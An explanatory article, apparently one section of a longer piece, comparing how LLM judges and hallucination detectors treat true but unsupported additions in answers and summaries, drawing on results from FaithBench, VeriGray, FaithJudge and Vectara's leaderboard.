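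- The *faithfulness prompt* defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer doesn't support or that it contradicts. It banned outside knowledge.
- The *factuality prompt* defined a hallucination as a claim that contradicts the reference answer or the rest of the answer, or as a specific detail that is false. It explained that a detail can be absent from the reference without contradicting it.

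The table adds up the results for the three answering models. In each cell, the first figure is for the faithfulness prompt and the second for the factuality prompt. The last column gives the average Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotator.

| Judge | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.19 → 0.72 |
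| GPT-5 mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.41 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.30 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.29 → 0.33 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted, compared with 15% with the factuality prompt. Every judge raised fewer false alarms with the factuality prompt but also missed more hallucinations. Llama 3 8B missed almost two-thirds of the hallucinated answers with that prompt, too many for it to be a useful safeguard.

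Claude Opus 4.7 changed little between the prompts. It and GPT-5.4 were the strongest judges in the test, so ability alone can't explain the difference between them. Valjakka and colleagues did not look for the cause. GPT-5.4 may have applied the ban on outside knowledge literally, while Claude may have let its own knowledge influence the verdict.

If that is right, many of GPT-5.4's 381 "false alarms" are correct applications of the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they are errors only under the factuality rule. Nobody labelled the answers under the faithfulness rule, so the table can't show which judge is better at checking answers against a source, the skill that someone checking summaries may want.

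An entailment model with 11 billion parameters was stricter than any of the LLM judges. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations and missed only 6 actual hallucinations. Its kappa was at most 0.05, barely better than chance. The best threshold was 0.01, the lowest tested above zero, and it still gave a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.40. By contrast, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, mostly missed hallucinations.

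The factuality prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a short and a long prompt for each definition. Kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the long one, compared with 0.71 with the short factuality prompt and 0.74 with the long one. Changing the definition therefore affected agreement more than lengthening the instructions, which lowered kappa for faithfulness and barely changed it for factuality. A third prompt, with more rules for special cases, was no better overall.

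Testing the judges on a few obvious examples would not have exposed the problem with Llama 3 8B, because all seven correctly applied the factuality prompt to six simple test cases, including a right answer with a true addition.

### Removing the elaborations

To test whether added detail caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues tried removing it. They started with 140 answers that two annotators had both accepted. One correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that it is the capital of Victoria, while the reference answer was just "Melbourne".

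GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, cut each answer down to its core. It could delete words but not change, add or reorder them. People checked the results and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

GPT-5 mini then judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The verdict changed from "hallucination" to "no hallucination" for 45 answers and in the other direction for only 4.

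This is good evidence that elaborations cause many of the false alarms, because the researchers changed nothing else. However, some of the deleted text was stock chatbot phrasing rather than useful background. One answer began "As a helpful and honest AI", and another explained that the model has no personal opinions. The judge also flagged almost a quarter of the bare answers, though all of them were correct, so some of its mistakes have little to do with elaboration.

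### What carries over to rewriting

These results all come from question answering, where almost any complete sentence goes beyond a one-word reference. A doctor's note or a news article supports much more of what a good rewrite says, so judges should flag a smaller share of correct rewrites. The aim may also differ. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, and criticise its use only where a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness.

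How hallucination is defined should affect automatic judges of rewrites too, because they also have to accept or flag true additions. Under the faithfulness prompt, a judge would flag both the definition of warfarin and the leg pain. Under the factuality prompt, it would accept the definition but might also accept the leg pain, because it can't check whether Mrs Lind had any. Neither prompt covers whether the reader wants the addition, which other researchers have had language models judge separately for simplified news stories.

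Judges may also be less reliable on longer text. With the factuality prompt, the three judges that agreed most with the annotator disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers with up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. On answers that stopped mid-sentence at a length limit, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.56, compared with 0.79 on complete answers. The second human annotator's agreement with the first fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.75. Many rewritten letters are far longer than any of these answers.

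Splitting a long text into claims did not clearly help detectors in tests by Tamber and colleagues, who tried many of them on four collections of labelled summaries. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy both when judging whole summaries (77.4%) and when judging separate claims (73.0%). The two settings also used different prompts, so the splitting may not explain the gap.

### Detectors on *FaithBench* and VeriGray

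Two collections of summaries have labels between "faithful" and "hallucinated", which makes them a more direct test. Researchers usually report *balanced accuracy* on them:

balanced accuracy = (share of hallucinated texts flagged + share of faithful texts accepted) / 2

*FaithBench* tested detectors in 2024, and even the best scored near 50%, which is what a program would score by guessing or by giving every text the same label.

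The scores are low partly because the team deliberately chose passages on which detectors had disagreed, including some of the detectors it then tested. The team also counted Benign additions as faithful, so detectors that flagged them for not being in the source scored lower.

Tamber and colleagues later repeated the test without the Benign and Questionable summaries. Among judges given only instructions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best, scoring 68.8%. With the same prompt, it scored about 80% or more on two other collections. Removing the disputed labels helped, but the remaining summaries were still hard to judge.

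Ding and colleagues gave language models the definitions of all seven VeriGray labels and had them classify single sentences. The table shows how well some of the detectors separated supported sentences from unfaithful ones.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences found | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
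| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B, trained to detect hallucinations | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained to check facts | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

GPT-5 did well by comparison, although it still missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. These figures leave out the Out-Dependent sentences, which contain the true additions, so they show how well a judge can find errors when there are no elaborations present.

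All the general-purpose language models had low recall on Out-Dependent sentences, labelling few of them correctly. GPT-5 with web pages labelled most of them as supported by the document. The web pages made GPT-5 right more often when it chose "Out-Dependent", but did not help it find more of these sentences. The search was also unusually easy, because it covered only pages that the annotators had saved as evidence for the Out-Dependent sentences.

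Retrieval can't help much if the judge never notices that the document lacks a fact. Ding and colleagues suspect that models draw on stored knowledge without realising it. A judge that associates green jackets with the Masters Tournament may treat the golf article as if it explained the connection. The human annotators of *FaithBench* made a similar mistake when they accepted 2014 as the year of the 46th Booker Prize. Making a judge quote the words that support each detail might expose more of these gaps, but the researchers didn't test this.

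The judges of short answers had the opposite problem and flagged too many true additions. This is probably because added facts are easy to notice when the reference is one word and easy to miss when it is a long article, though the prompts also differed.

A judge with these weaknesses can still save people work. Ding and colleagues tried accepting only the sentences that a judge labelled Explicitly-Supported. With web pages, GPT-5 gave this label to over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. If a hospital decided that this error rate was tolerable, its staff could check only the remaining sentences, which would include most of the added explanations.

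### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve LLM judges by giving them examples of human labelling. Their method, FaithJudge, uses the ten summaries that *FaithBench* has of every passage. To judge one summary, the model receives the other nine, along with the spans that people marked in them, the related parts of the passage and the labels.

With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%, again excluding the Benign and Questionable summaries. It flagged 322 of the 396 Unwanted summaries and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

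The method also helped on RAGTruth, raising balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses and from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions.

The examples did not help the judge recognise harmless additions. In a separate test, the researchers gave it three labels to choose from: Consistent, Benign and Unwanted.

| Annotators' label | Judge: Consistent | Judge: Benign | Judge: Unwanted |
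|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (203) | 179 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign (84) | 51 | 10 | 23 |
| Questionable (67) | 28 | 13 | 26 |
| Unwanted (396) | 84 | 18 | 294 |

The judge labelled only 10 of the 84 Benign summaries correctly and called most of the others Consistent, much as GPT-5 did with Out-Dependent sentences on VeriGray. Of the 45 summaries it labelled Benign, annotators had called 18 Unwanted. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only to sort summaries into two groups.

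Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from the labels, since people often disagreed about which additions were Benign, and the researchers noticed some wrong annotations. If the examples shown to a judge contain the same mistake as the label of the summary being judged, the judge is marked correct for copying it. The improvement may therefore come partly from predicting these particular annotators better.

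FaithJudge needs labelled summaries of the same source, so it suits a ranking in which every model summarises the same passages. Nobody has such summaries for a new document like the note about Mrs Lind.

Both tests that included a middle category used judges from 2025 or earlier. Valjakka and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but gave them only two labels to choose from. Current models may be better at noticing true additions than these tests suggest.

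### How a public ranking counts true additions

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard is a prominent example of automatic judging. Its current version uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Models must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, under the prompt that bans inference and internal knowledge.

Vectara's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and their share is the published rate. The rate excludes refusals, but the leaderboard lists how often each model answered. According to dev.co, the detector is now HHEM-2.3 and the last update was in May 2026.

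The leaderboard has no separate category for true additions, and Vectara doesn't specify how its detector should score them. They break the rules of the prompt, so they presumably count as hallucinations whenever the detector flags them. The training data of an earlier version, HHEM-2.1-Open, supports this reading because it included RAGTruth, where a true addition is still labelled a hallucination. A correct definition of warfarin could therefore count against a model as much as the invented leg pain.

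When the new version started, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. CodingFleet reproduces some of the figures from May 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Among the Claude models here, the smallest has the lowest rate and the largest has the highest. Larger models store more facts, so they may be adding more true background, or they may be making more mistakes. The published rates fit either explanation. The difference matters because counting benign additions moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet well down the *FaithBench* ranking.

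Detector errors also affect the rates. Let *h* be the share of summaries that really contain a hallucination, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of clean summaries that it flags by mistake. Then

reported rate = *h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Suppose a model hallucinates in 7% of its summaries, and the detector flags 80% of those summaries and 5% of the clean ones. The reported rate is then 0.07 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.05, or about 10%, and almost half of the flagged summaries are clean. These error rates are illustrative. The open version of the HHEM-2.1 detector averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries from four collections, and the commercial version may be better.

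Tamber and colleagues compared how the older leaderboard and FaithJudge ranked ten models with the ranking from human labels, counting Benign and Questionable additions as hallucinations. Of the 45 pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6. FaithJudge was therefore clearly better at ranking models by how strictly they keep to a source. Ranking them for readers who welcome true explanations would require a count that doesn't treat those explanations as hallucinations.
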